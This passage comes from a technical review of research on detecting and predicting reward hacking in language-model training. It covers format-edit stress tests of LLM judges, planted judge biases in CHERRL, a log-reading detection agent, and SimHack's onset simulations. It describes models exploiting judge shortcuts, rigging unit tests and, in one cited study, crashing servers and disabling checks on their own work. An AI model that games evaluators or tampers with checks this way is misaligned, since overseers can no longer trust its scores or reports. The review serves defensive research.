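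When a format edit failed the audit, the detector's false-positive rate (the share of honest outputs it flags) rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. In 23 cases, an edit passed although people thought the meaning had changed, and the gaming scores in those cases had a correlation of only 0.31 with human labels. Many of the failures involved heavily compressed summaries.

### When G leaves its range

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only if neither change in score is negative. In their own example of gaming, reformatting lowered the score by 0.31 and rewording raised it by 0.12. The table, which ignores ε, shows G for this example, their legitimate example and two invented cases.

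| Case | Δ_fmt | Δ_cnt | G | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published example, legitimate | +0.08 | +0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| Published example, gaming | +0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | Yes |
| Rewording helps even more | +0.31 | −0.40 | −3.44 | No |
| Evaluator barely reacts to either edit | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.67 | Yes |

The third case should be at least as suspicious as the second, because the score depends just as much on format and the original wording is even worse. But its denominator is negative, so the detector does not flag it. Replacing negative changes with zero would fix this and keep G between 0 and 1, but the appendices contain no such rule.

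The fourth case arises because the content edits are meant to show how the score responds to content quality, but they must pass the same audit as the format edits, so they preserve meaning. An ideal judge would give a paraphrase the same score as the original. Both score changes would then be close to zero, and G would depend mostly on noise. To measure sensitivity to content, the investigator would have to alter the content, for instance by deleting a correct step or adding a false claim.

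The direction of the format edit also matters. In one experiment, adding bullets and headings to summaries raised their scores by 0.23 on average. This is good evidence that the judge rewards bullets and headings, but weaker evidence that the original summaries exploited this, since they could have scored higher with more formatting.

An appendix offers a proof that a high G implies an inflated score. Let H(y) be the output's true value, on the same scale as J(y). If G exceeds a threshold τ, the theorem puts the expected gap J(y) − H(y) at no less than

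τ/(1 − τ) · Δ_cnt − (allowances for errors in the audit)

For τ = 0.6 and a perfect audit, the minimum gap between the judge's score and the value people would give is 1.5 times Δ_cnt. Suppose people would value an answer at 0.70 in any format, and a judge gives it 0.70 with bullets, 0.40 without them and 0.65 when paraphrased. Δ_cnt is 0.05 and G is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, so the gap should be at least 0.075. The actual gap is zero, because the judge scored the original correctly and underrated the plain version. The proof needs the extra assumption that the judge does not underrate reformatted text. Its algebra also assumes that the denominator of G is positive. In the published gaming example, the bound is −0.18 before any allowance for the audit, so it would not show that the score was inflated even if the theorem were correct.

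### The reinforcement learning figures

For reinforcement learning, Akter and colleagues propose changing the physics, the boundaries of the environment or the noise in the agent's observations. If a small change removes a high reward, they infer that the agent was exploiting a bug in the simulator. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the hopper experiments showed that a controller can fall over when its torso becomes slightly heavier even if it hasn't exploited any bug.

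The Evaluator Stress Test had a reported precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and three environments built to provoke reward hacking. Three experts labelled the episodes, agreed closely and found hacking in 21.3%. The test's F1 score was 0.800, compared with 0.705 for the best general anomaly detector tested, which measures how far a policy departs from expert demonstrations.

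However, these results come from six detectors, described in the appendix, that do not perturb the physics or anything else. Two compare the proxy reward with the true reward. The others check for odd reward statistics, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high or low scores, and tampering with the reward signal. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for the same six detectors, and it does not mention the stress test. The figures are therefore evidence for those detectors and do not test the physics version of EST.

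Two of the detectors also need the true reward, which developers often don't have. Removing either one cut the F1 score to about 0.76, a larger loss than removing any other detector. An investigator who can measure the true reward in every episode has a much easier problem than the one described in the previous section.

The detectors made mistakes even with the true reward available. They raised an alarm when a simulated robot tried running backwards, although this exploration eventually made its movement 12% more energy-efficient. They missed a recommendation system that drifted towards clickbait, because the divergence between its proxy and true rewards reached only 0.24, below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Of 50 false alarms the researchers examined, 42% involved useful exploration.

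### Precision and recall on language-model outputs

The language-model study does use EST. Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, handling unsafe requests and writing long answers with citations. They used two training methods and two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, for a total of 32 combinations of model size, task, training method and judge. Three people rated each of 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 per task.

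The full detector combines EST with two other signals. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other checks for answers that become more accurate while their reasoning gets worse. The table compares the combination with some of the alternatives.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response only | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 |
| Several judges combined | 67.3% | 70.2% | 0.687 |
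| Full detector without EST | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |
| Judge with a prompt that resists gaming | 71.3% | 68.7% | 0.700 |
| Full detector | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Full detector with the resistant judge | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.789 |

EST adds four points to the F-1, a useful but modest gain. When the researchers used new kinds of edit, such as changing the formality or reordering sentences, the F-1 fell only to 0.709 with the threshold unchanged. On models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen, it was 0.741 and 0.727, again without retuning.

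The abstract gives higher figures, a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, which correspond to an F-1 of 0.763. In the table of results by task and judge, these exact numbers appear both in the "overall" row and in the row for summaries judged by GPT-4, which is the best of the eight rows on all three measures. Overall precision or recall cannot equal the best row's value when every other row is lower.

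The appendices show that the lower F-1, 0.734, is the average of five rows, but they do not resolve the conflict. Four rows cover summaries and instructions with each judge, and the fifth covers school mathematics problems, which are not one of the four tasks. The rows for unsafe requests and long answers are missing, although the paper presents 0.734 as the result for all 1,200 examples. Averaging all 32 combinations gives a precision of about 72.7%, a recall of 76.1% and an F-1 of 0.744, which matches neither published figure.

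A difference in threshold does not explain the two values either, because the appendices contradict each other. One gives the lower precision and recall for a threshold of 0.5 and the higher ones for 0.6, while another gives the lower ones for 0.6. The first account is also impossible if only the threshold changed. Every output that scores above 0.6 also scores above 0.5, so raising the threshold cannot raise recall from 75.2% to 78.6%.

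Another repeated pair of numbers is 0.534 and 0.734, which are the F-1 scores for length and the full detector and, in a separate table, the AUROCs for length and G. An exact match in both is unlikely, because F-1 and AUROC measure different things and the AUROCs concern EST alone. It is still reasonable to conclude that the detector beats simple checks on length and format, but the third decimal place means little until someone recalculates the results from the raw labels.

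The labels are hard to judge because whether raters treat headings as gaming or good organisation depends on the instructions they were given. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that accompanies the paper states that the full instructions were not published.

### A warning three checkpoints early

Akter and colleagues saved each model at ten checkpoints during training. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last. The Llama judge's correlation with human scores fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The alarm went off at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama. Across all experiments, the median warning came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

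This warning came from the correlation tracker, not from editing outputs. The tracker raises an alarm when the fall in correlation exceeds its usual size by two standard deviations. The monitoring protocol uses the first five checkpoints to establish that usual size, so no alarm is possible until the sixth. Both reported alarms came within the first five. A developer following the protocol would have had to wait at least two more checkpoints in one case and three in the other, which would have used up most or all of a typical lead time.

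The tracker also needs current human scores. The researchers state that monitoring requires no new human labels after calibration, apart from occasional audits, but calculating a correlation with human scores requires collecting them. Spread evenly over 32 combinations and ten checkpoints, the 1,200 labelled pairs would provide fewer than four pairs for each combination at each checkpoint, too few to measure a correlation.

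The lead time depends on a generous definition, which counts a decline as noticeable only once people prefer the model's outputs less than half the time. Suppose this win rate is 70%, 65%, 58%, 52% and 48% at five successive checkpoints. An alarm at the second checkpoint would count as three checkpoints early, although the human ratings were already falling. A fair comparison would set the alarm against someone watching the same human ratings for any sustained fall.

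### Gaming that survives a change of format

EST can miss faults that do not depend on format, such as false statements. To measure how often it does, Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples of each of three such faults. The table shows the share of examples that each method caught.

| Fault | EST | Correlation tracker | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming that depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
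| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

EST's recall on the last three faults is not far above the 6.2% of honest outputs that the detector flags anyway. The tracker does much better because human scores enter its calculation. If the raters fail to spot an invented citation, they may score the answer as highly as the judge does, and the correlation will not fall. (None of the percentages in the last three rows corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 150, so they may be averages over several runs.)

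A model can also learn to evade the test. Training models to keep gaming the evaluator while holding their scores steady under the edits lowered precision to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%, and raised the false-positive rate to 12.3%. Combining all the signals with the resistant judge recovered most of the lost performance.

The same concern applies to using the detector to correct training. The researchers reduced the scores of flagged outputs by 20%, varied the judge at random and filtered out suspicious data. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, compared with 54.2% for extra computation without the detector. It is unclear which intervention helped, because one table lists 60.4% for the score reduction alone, while another lists only 57.6% for the score reduction and filtering together.

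### Most alarms are false when gaming is rare

Raters found gaming in roughly 18% of the outputs. In a deployed system it might be much rarer, which would lower the detector's precision, as in the earlier example of policy B. If p is the share of gamed outputs, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

With the reported recall of 78.6% and false-positive rate of 6.2%, precision would be only about 11% if 1% of outputs were gamed.

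A stricter audit of the edits lowers the false-positive rate to 3.1% and the recall to 71.3%. The table shows each audit's precision at several rates of gaming.

| Share of outputs gamed | Standard audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 72% | 83% |
| 4.8% | 39% | 54% |
| 1% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

The lower rates are realistic in at least some settings. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* searched past test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for cases where a model had succeeded by cheating. It found cheating in at least 0.3% of records on one set of cybersecurity challenges and in 4.8% on another, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On a coding test, models disabled the checks on their own work in at least 0.2% of records. EST was not designed for tasks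 like these, so the figures only indicate how rare successful cheating can be. A policy trained hard against a single judge may game it far more often.

The calculation also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as gaming becomes rarer. They may not, because rare cases early in training could be subtler than the ones in the study. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since another of the paper's tables gives 5.1%, which would raise the precision at 1% prevalence to about 13%.

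A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by monitoring the share of outputs flagged in each batch. Akter and colleagues intervene in training when the detector flags more than 10% of a batch. With the standard audit, the detector flags 6.2% of outputs when none are gamed and 10% when about 5% are. A large batch can therefore reveal a substantial rise in gaming even if individual flags are unreliable. In a batch of 50, though, a model that never games has about a 9% chance of triggering the intervention.

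### Testing whether the ranking changes

Requiring a score to stay the same after an edit can be too strict. Putting an answer inside ten pairs of quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could reasonably mark it down for style. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by editing two responses in the same way and checking whether a reward model still prefers the better one. If the quotation marks lower each response's score by 0.3 points, the preference should not change.

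They applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some edits add meaningless text or typing errors, and others paraphrase the prompt and both responses. A few are deliberately misleading, such as one that adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one. These comments do not affect what either program does.

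All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and some edits made them worse than chance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping these two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so some of the original accuracy came from recognising the box. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the leader on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

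Wu and colleagues measure how fragile the evaluator is, whereas EST is meant to show that a policy has exploited it. Suppose a judge adds 2 points for bullets, so a bulleted answer worth 5 points scores 7 and beats a plain answer worth 6. Adding quotation marks to both answers leaves this mistaken ranking unchanged, so it looks stable, but removing the bullets reverses it. An investigator who compares rankings must still guess which feature matters, just as a bank supervisor must guess which shock to vary.

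The meaning checks in reWordBench are also imperfect. For edits such as translating a text into Spanish and back, reWordBench required a similarity of only 0.7, measured with a different model from the one in EST. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand. A reward model may therefore occasionally be right to change its preference after one of these edits.

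They also used paraphrases to make a reward model more robust. Their training adds a penalty whenever the model gives different scores to a response and its paraphrase:

[R(y) − s]² + α[R(y) − R(y′)]²

Here s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase and α sets the strength of the penalty. Edits now reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on ordinary chat, down from 15.3, and by 15.8 on coding and mathematics, down from 20.7. Most of these edits were not paraphrases, so the robustness carried over to changes not seen in training. Accuracy on the original chat questions dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. When the robust and ordinary reward models were each used to pick the best of 64 responses, an LLM judge usually preferred the robust model's pick, though by no more than 59% to 41% where there were no ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to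 compare other training methods.

EST could raise false alarms on a reward model trained this way, because EST's content edits are largely paraphrases. The training pushes Δ_cnt towards zero, so G approaches 1 if the model remains even slightly sensitive to format. If reformatting lowers a score by 0.02 and paraphrasing lowers it by 0.001, G is about 0.95 and the detector flags the output, although format hardly affects the score. The small Δ_fmt would show that the alarm is trivial, so an investigator should check both score changes before relying on their ratio.

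## Dating and predicting the onset of reward hacking

Akter and colleagues measured how early their alarm came relative to when people noticed a decline in quality. Nobody could tell when the reward hacking had begun without a full list of the judge's flaws, which nobody had. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in the judge and recording how often the policy exploits it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment for studying when reward hacking begins. It covers rubric-based training, in which an LLM judge scores each answer against written criteria. Developers use this training for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

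### A planted bias with a known start

CHERRL scores every answer twice with the same language model. One prompt asks the model to judge quality, which gives the clean score. Another asks only whether the answer contains a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself, and awards a bonus of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises the biased score:

J_biased = J_clean + α · bonus

The researchers dated the onset of hacking with two measurements at each training step t. The reward gap G(t) is the average of J_biased − J_clean over all outputs. Since the bonus is 0 or 1, the gap is α times the share of outputs that earn it. The researchers set α to 0.5 in their main experiments, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of outputs earn the bonus. The shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring outputs (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) in which pattern-matching software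 finds the shortcut. Shortcuts are more common in this group than among outputs in general, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify.

After smoothing both measurements over five steps, the researchers define the onset for a pair of thresholds as

the earliest t at which G(t) ≥ g and M(t) ≥ m

Combining three values of the threshold g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four values of the threshold m (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gives twelve candidate dates. The most common date is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest show how much the date depends on the thresholds.

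The rule dates the spread of the shortcut, which may begin while true quality is still improving, so it does not require the clean score to fall. The shortcut may first appear before this date. Two of the researchers read samples of high-scoring outputs from before the onset, with a third settling disagreements. In four of the six runs with hacking, they found at least a weak form of the shortcut in 90% to 100% of the samples. The shortcut went clearly from rare to common in only one run, where it involved formatting.

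The clean score serves the same purpose as the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' work, and it is also a proxy. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is about as large as the gap thresholds, but it cancels out of the gap because J_clean appears in both scores.

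### Which shortcuts a policy finds early

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. They planted four biases in each of two tasks: answering medical questions (HealthBench) and following detailed instructions (VerInstruct). Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

| Task | Planted shortcut | Onset | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
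|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Set phrase ("feel free") | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Set words ("empower") | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | None | – | – |
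| VerInstruct | Polite or reassuring closing | None | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two remaining shortcuts were too rare in their tasks for the policy to find in the time available. Longer training might have led the policy to exploit them too.

The last column is an odds ratio that measures whether the shortcut tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any run reached its onset. An answer is successful if its clean score exceeds 0.5. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the shortcut, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54. A ratio of 1 means that the shortcut is equally common in both.

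Shortcuts with higher odds ratios generally took hold earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the ratio and the onset. A plausible explanation is that when a shortcut usually appears in bad answers, the policy loses reward for quality by imitating those answers, and the bonus has to overcome that loss.

Six runs are weak evidence for such a rule, though. A correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and this one depends heavily on the two self-praise runs. The ranking of the other four runs by ratio changes with the period used to calculate it. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the format shortcut in VerInstruct and 0.78 for the set phrase in HealthBench, although the set phrase took hold 210 steps earlier.

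The size of the bonus also affects when hacking starts. For the set phrase in HealthBench, raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the onset from step 133 to step 91, and raising it to 1.0 moved it to step 70. Each extra 0.1 of bonus therefore brought the onset forward by about 21 steps between 0.3 and 0.5, but by only about 4 steps between 0.5 and 1.0. So even a fairly small bias in a judge can make hacking start early, and halving a large bias may not delay it much.

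For the format shortcut, the reference onset also came earlier, moving from step 316 to step 262, but this may partly reflect the measurement. Prevalence reached 20% at almost the same step for all three values of α (171, 171 and 169). If the gap thresholds stayed fixed, a gap of 0.08 would require 27% of outputs to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1. The rule would then date the onset earlier for the larger bonus even if the policy behaved identically.

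Once hacking started, it spread faster when the model could produce the shortcut easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each shortcut directly, it produced the set words, closings and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the three-part format in only 66%. In the 100 steps after onset, the prevalence of hacking rose by at least 40 percentage points in every run except the one with the format shortcut.

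The hacked models generally learned less from training than the cleanly trained model did. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the clean score, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training on scores with a planted bias. On HealthBench, two of the three hacked models scored below the cleanly trained model but above the untrained one. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking requires the true reward to fall below that of the base policy, so those two models would not count as hacking if the benchmark score is the true reward.

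### An agent that reads the training logs

Because the onsets are known, the researchers can grade detectors. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading logs, counting patterns and running Python code. Like a developer would normally, it sees each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but it doesn't see the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, measures how common that shortcut is at intermediate steps, and narrows down the step where its use rose sharply. If no proposed shortcut passes these checks, the agent can finish without raising an alarm.

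The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running on four models and given the same logs. They also tried a simpler monitor that reads the policy's written reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, without access to scores or tools. The table shows how far each detector's dates fell outside the reference ranges in the six hacking runs.

| Detector | Total steps outside the ranges | Earliest miss | Latest miss | Runs with no alarm |
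|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 11 | 6 early | None | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 15 early | 4 late | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 80 | None | 59 late | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 15 early | 57 late | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 224 | 180 early | 15 late | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 329 | 302 early | 22 late | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 172 | 146 early | 8 late | 3 |

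RHDA was the most accurate with either model. Its better version was off by 20 steps on average when measured against the reference onset instead of the range. Most of that error came from the format shortcut in VerInstruct, where it chose step 383 instead of 301 but stayed within the 142-step range. The comparison with Claude Code on the same Qwen model suggests that the search procedure helps, although 59 of that baseline's 80 steps of error came from a single run. The reasoning monitor did no better with access to the scores and still missed all three HealthBench runs.

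The false-alarm rate is unknown, because hacking occurred in every run that the detectors examined. The researchers did not include the two runs with a planted bias and no hacking, which would have been natural controls. An agent that always reported hacking would also have been correct in all six runs, and only its onset dates would have distinguished it from a working detector.

Some of the early alarms show how false alarms might arise. Claude Code with Haiku put the start of self-praise in HealthBench 302 steps too early because it blamed longer answers. With Opus, it dated the format shortcut to step 121, citing extra Markdown formatting. The longer answers and extra formatting may have been harmless trends, or the policy may have been exploiting a preference that the judge already had. RHDA sometimes gave nearly the right date but a misleading diagnosis. In the run with the "feel free"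 phrase, it cited the phrase as evidence but labelled the problem as growing length, so a developer who acted on the label would have fixed the wrong flaw.

RHDA also worked backwards from complete logs, finding the shortcut by comparing early answers with late ones, when the shortcut was most obvious. During training there are no later answers to compare, so the agent might not detect hacking within a few steps of the onset, even if it can date the onset that closely afterwards. When limited to very few tool calls, the agent tended to name a step near the end of the run. In one trial with a weaker model, it named step 631, the last one, when the onset was at step 116.

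Examining one run with this method cost about 5 cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus, so a developer could afford to repeat it throughout training. Testing it that way, with clean runs included, would give a much better idea of its value as a warning.

### Simulating a run before it happens

Even an early alarm during training comes after the developer has paid for part of the run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when reward hacking would begin before starting training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, again with GRPO, and left one of two known loopholes open in each run.

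In the Overwrite loophole, the prompt mentions a testing function, `run_tests()`, but does not show it. The model can write its own version, which an incorrect solution may pass. In the Lazy loophole, the model can earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem, for instance by hardcoding their answers. In both cases, code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check.

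Software labels every answer as correct, hacking or other. Under Overwrite, an answer counts as hacking if its tests are rigged, even if the solution works or the rigged tests fail to earn the reward. The label therefore covers some answers that are not reward hacking in the strict sense of gaining reward without doing the task.

The researchers define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. This places onset much later than CHERRL's definition, under which it can occur when the bonus reaches 16% of outputs. The researchers' 325 runs used 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, problems and their order, learning rate, and number of answers (rollouts) sampled per problem. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

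SimHack replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each problem, the table holds the chance that the next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. These chances start at p_c, p_h and p_o, which the researchers estimate by sampling the untrained policy. Training is represented by two offsets that start at zero, Δ_c for correct answers and Δ_h for hacks:

P(hack) = p_h · e^(Δ_h) / [p_h · e^(Δ_h) + p_c · e^(Δ_c) + p_o]

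At each simulated step, the program draws answers at random for the problems that the recipe schedules. It gives each answer the advantage that GRPO would:

a = (reward − mean reward for the problem) / standard deviation

It then updates the offsets for every problem, including those not in the current batch. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

Δ(t + 1) = Δ(t) + η · [A(t) · Δ(t) + b(t)]

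where η follows the learning rate. A(t) amplifies or suppresses a tendency that training has already created, and b(t) adds a push that does not depend on it. Both are weighted sums of the advantages in the batch. The weights describe how strongly a rewarded hack or correct answer on one problem affects behaviour on another, and SimHack learns them from real reference runs. With 992 problems and two behaviours, a full table of pairwise weights would have nearly 4 million entries. SimHack instead gives each combination of problem and behaviour a few short lists of numbers and calculates the weights from those.

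The formula for P(hack) shows why hacking can seem to start suddenly. Suppose that the untrained policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, and that Δ_h rises by 0.05 per step while Δ_c stays at zero.

| Step | Δ_h | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 40 | 2 | 7% | 19% |
| 80 | 4 | 36% | 13% |
| 120 | 6 | 80% | 4% |

The underlying pressure towards hacking stays constant, but the share of hacks rises by 6 percentage points in the first 40 steps and by 44 in the last 40. The date of onset also depends heavily on the threshold used to define it. The share reaches 5% at about step 33, 16% at about step 59 and 50% at about step 92.

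### How accurate the predictions were

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe, then used it to predict when reward hacking would begin in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. For each recipe, they ran 100 simulations and trained the real model ten times. As a baseline, they split the ten real runs in half at random, used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other, and repeated this 100 times.

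| Recipe | Error in median, SimHack | Error in median, five real runs | 20th-percentile loss, SimHack | 20th-percentile loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
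| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The published median error of 11.3% is the average in the last row. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed orders of the eight recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. This is impressive for a simulator that had data from only a smaller model and a single recipe.

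Both methods have zero error with the lower learning rate, probably because none of those runs reached the threshold. When a run never reaches it, the researchers record its onset as the final step, which both methods correctly predicted. Excluding this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the baseline.

The baseline is also weak. Suppose the two halves of a set of ten runs have medians of 90 and 110. The baseline predicts each median from the other, with an error of about 20%, whereas a fixed prediction of 100 would be off by about 10% for either half. A well-centred prediction can thus halve the baseline's error. SimHack's predictions were evidently well centred, which is useful, but this does not mean that simulated runs contain more information than real ones.

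The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49. By this count, SimHack takes less compute when a developer compares three or more recipes. But to estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers also sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 Overwrite problems, about a million answers in all. Roughly 4,000 ordinary training steps would use as many. The published compute comparison does not quantify this sampling.

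### What brings the onset forward

Most of the eight recipes change only one ingredient, so they also serve as a sensitivity analysis. Sampling more answers per problem made reward hacking start earlier. Training can reinforce a hack only after one has appeared, and if the policy hacks a problem 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one hack rises from 8% with 16 samples to 27% with 64.

However, this comparison measures onset in training steps, and a run with 64 rollouts uses four times as many answers per step as one with 16. If hacking began after half as many steps in the 64-rollout run, the policy would still have produced twice as many answers by then. More rollouts may therefore make hacking begin at an earlier step without reducing the number of answers the policy needs to learn the hack.

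The learning rate had a large effect, if the explanation for the zero errors is right. Hacking typically came to dominate within the run at 7 × 10⁻⁵ but not at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A lower rate also slows the learning of legitimate solutions, so a developer would have to check how much the policy had learned by the end of each run.

Putting easy problems first also led to an early onset, although developers often use this order to help models learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when the policy rarely solves them and hacks face little competition. The GRPO formula supports this explanation. If all the code compiles and a share s of the answers earns full reward, each of those answers has an advantage of √[(1 − s)/s]. When one hack is the only success among 16 answers, its advantage is 3.9. When eight correct answers also succeed, it falls to 0.9.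 If all 16 succeed, it is zero, and that problem does not reinforce the hack.

Policies that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach the onset threshold sooner, and some took substantially longer than policies that had hacked less. A developer who ranked models by a quick test before training could therefore choose the wrong one. Model size also changed the trajectory, but the weights learned from the smaller model transferred well enough to predict the larger model's onsets.

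Developers can also alter the weight updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight changes shifted much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematics problems. A developer who doesn't know about the loophole may not have a clean run to use.

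### When to stop

Repeated runs of the same recipe varied widely. In the baseline, medians from two sets of five runs differed by 23.5% on average and by more than 40% for two recipes. Single runs vary more than medians, so a developer who trains once and sees no hacking by step 100 has learned little about when the next run will start hacking.

For the same reason, the median is a poor guide to when to stop. If a developer stops every run at the median onset, hacking will already dominate half of them. Stopping at the 20th percentile reduces this to about one in five. Comparing recipes by the 20th percentile instead of the median can also change which one looks safer. Suppose recipe A always reaches onset between steps 140 and 160, while recipe B has a median of 200 but reaches onset before step 90 in a fifth of runs. B looks safer by the median, but A is the better choice for a run of 130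 steps.

The researchers grade predictions of the 20th percentile with a loss that multiplies the relative error by 0.8 if the prediction is too late and by 0.2 if it is too early. A prediction 10% too late therefore has a loss of 0.08, the same as one 40% too early. This weighting is sensible because stopping late may ruin the model, whereas stopping early wastes some training.

SimHack has little advantage on this measure. Its average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, and it did worse on three of the seven recipes with any error. With 32 rollouts its loss was 0.144, nearly four times the baseline's and equivalent to a prediction 18% too late. The simulator is therefore more convincing for ranking recipes than for setting a stopping time. Ten real runs also give only a rough estimate of the true 20th percentile, because the estimate depends mainly on the two or three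 earliest onsets.

### Reordering the problems

The researchers tested the simulator's rankings by using it to choose a curriculum, the order in which training presents problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and picked the four most promising. They then trained real models on these four and on four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most-hacked first and most-hacked last.

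The four chosen orders reached the onset of reward hacking 96.6% later on average. Before onset, their rate of correct answers without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not come from learning less. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

This is good evidence that the order of the problems matters. It is weaker evidence that the simulator helped, because people had already designed the candidate orders to delay hacking. The researchers did not train models on the orders that the simulator ranked poorly. If those orders had also doubled the time to onset, the improvement would have come from the designs rather than the simulator's ranking.

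SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on one of them spreads to the rest. Under the Lazy loophole, the top-ranked problem had produced a program that returned stored answers for three inputs. Such programs were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but they came to dominate training. A developer who inspected only the most frequent failures would have missed them. The evidence for this ranking consists of sample programs, not a training run that leaves out the top-ranked problems.

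### Unknown flaws and rare hacks

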